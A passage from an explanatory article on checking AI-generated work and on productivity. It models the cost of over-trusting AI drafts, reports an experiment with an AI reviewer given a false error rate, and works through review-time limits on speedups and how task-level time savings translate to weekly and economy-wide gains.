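The person should therefore stop once that share has fallen to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 percent. This takes κ × ln(*q* ÷ 0.0085) minutes, so checking takes longer when the model is less reliable.

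Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 20 percent of drafts. One worker knows this, and another believes the figure is 2 percent. The table shows the rounded average minutes per draft, excluding time for instructions and waiting, which is the same for both workers.

| | Believes 20%, correctly | Believes 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Fixing mistakes found | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Time before submission | 17.7 | 5.4 |
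| Share of finished work with a mistake | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of missed mistakes | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 22.8 | 56.3 |

The worker who trusts the AI too much submits about 12 minutes sooner but lets through ten times as many mistakes. Each draft takes 33.5 minutes longer overall when later repairs are included. A trial that stops timing at submission would record the 12 minutes saved but not the time spent on repairs.

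Given these figures, trusting the AI too little is safer than trusting it too much. Someone who believes the AI is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about seven minutes per draft on unnecessary checking.

Low stakes, the other possible explanation for the BCG consultants' errors, produce almost the same result in this model. For a worker who knows the true error rate but personally bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile only until the share of drafts with a mistake falls to 10 percent, which takes about 3.5 minutes. Telling workers how often the AI is wrong would help only those who had misjudged its error rate.

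The exact figures rest on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one mistake that matters.
- The chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the person has already looked.
- Repairs introduce no new mistakes.
- The person tries to minimise total time, including later costs that fall on others.
- The person decides in advance how long to check and does not stop at the first mistake.

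Some of these assumptions are unrealistic. Long documents often contain several mistakes, and a reader may never notice a misunderstanding that runs through a whole report, however long they spend on it. The main prediction is that a worker who trusts the AI too much checks its work for no longer than one who judges it correctly, and catches no more mistakes. This holds whatever the shape of the formula for finding mistakes.

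Lijo tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. A version of Anthropic's model Claude reviewed short briefs with nine figures taken from company filings. It could look up the source lines one at a time, and the prompt equated each lookup with 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error with 10 hours. The drafts had an error rate of 30 percent. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it gave the true rate. With the false rate, 22.5 percent of the 40 finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none with the true rate.

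This agrees with the prediction about over-trust. But in a related test, 96 percent of reviews involved checking either every line or none, whereas the model predicts that checking rises gradually with the error rate. Lijo states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, who may also get tired or bored and aren't told how many minutes each mistake wastes. The research brief *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization* mentions related experiments in which people judged images. AI could raise their accuracy, but its effect depended on how well they assessed their own ability.

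### How review time limits the speedup

The GDPval study contains figures for the time that review takes. On 220 of its assignments, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves, and other experts took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. If someone reviews every output at that pace, even a perfect model that answers instantly can make the job at most

404 ÷ 109 = 3.7 times as fast.

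That is a 73 percent reduction in time. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per draft, which lowers the limit to about 3.6.

Real models fall short of the limit because some drafts aren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert reviews one draft and does the whole job by hand if it is worse than a human expert's version. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 39 percent of the time, so the average job would take

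4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

This is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, which saves 11 percent of the time. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times as fast, which saves 28 percent. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, experts would have lost time either way.

These figures are calculations, not results from a trial in which people worked with the models. They probably overstate the time repairs take, since fixing a draft is often quicker than starting again. A draft can also lose to an expert's version and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, the calculations assume that review catches every unsatisfactory draft, and they leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. About 3 percent of ratings classed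 the losing drafts as catastrophic.

The limit of 3.7 is approximate. The 404 minutes come from experts' own reports, which other experts checked. But the summary table for the same 220 assignments gives an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, which would raise the limit to 5.2. The researchers don't explain the difference. The 109 minutes come from graders who were seeing an assignment for the first time and had at least two versions to compare. Someone reviewing a draft of their own assignment would already know what it required and might finish sooner.

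The limit applies only if people review everything at the same pace. They can exceed it by checking only a sample or by using tests that find errors quickly. Better models make it more reasonable to skip some checks, but someone still has to establish how often the model fails at that kind of work. Using the figures in the example above, Lijo calculates that a worker would need to see 352 correct drafts in a row to be 95 percent confident that checking was no longer worth the time.

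### From a faster task to a shorter week

A saving on one task is much larger than the saving on the whole job. Suppose that writing fills a fifth of a 40-hour week and AI cuts writing time by 40 percent. The eight hours of writing become 4.8, which frees 3.2 hours:

share of the week × share of time saved = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Even a tool that did all the writing instantly would free only 20 percent of the week. If AI suits only half of the writing, or the person uses it only half the time, the saving falls from 8 percent to 4 percent.

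In the office trial by Dillon and colleagues, the 11 percent of time saved on email was only about 3 percent of a 40-hour week.

Survey evidence also suggests that large savings are confined to a few activities. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average time saving of 1.9 percent across 156 work activities. The highest was 11.8 percent, for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten activities took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customers' complaints. These figures are rough, because people can badly misjudge their own time savings, as METR's programmers did, but most are far below those from trials of a single well-chosen task.

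Forecasts for whole economies often start from such trials. Coupé and Wu describe how the economist Daron Acemoglu took an average saving of 27 percent from two studies, one of them by Noy and Zhang, and multiplied it by the 57 percent of jobs exposed to AI to get an overall cost saving of about 15 percent. Coupé and Wu's own estimate, a 17 percent gain in productivity, lowers the cost of a task by only about 14 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.17), which would make the overall saving about 8 percent. They warn that this gain doesn't mean employers will need 17 percent less labour, because AI can't speed up every task in a job and better quality doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of work.

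Time saved on a task raises output only if people can use it productively and the next stage of the work, such as code review, keeps up. Alex Imas writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains have yet to show up clearly in economy-wide statistics, and compares this with the slow appearance of gains from computers, which the economist Robert Solow remarked on in 1987.
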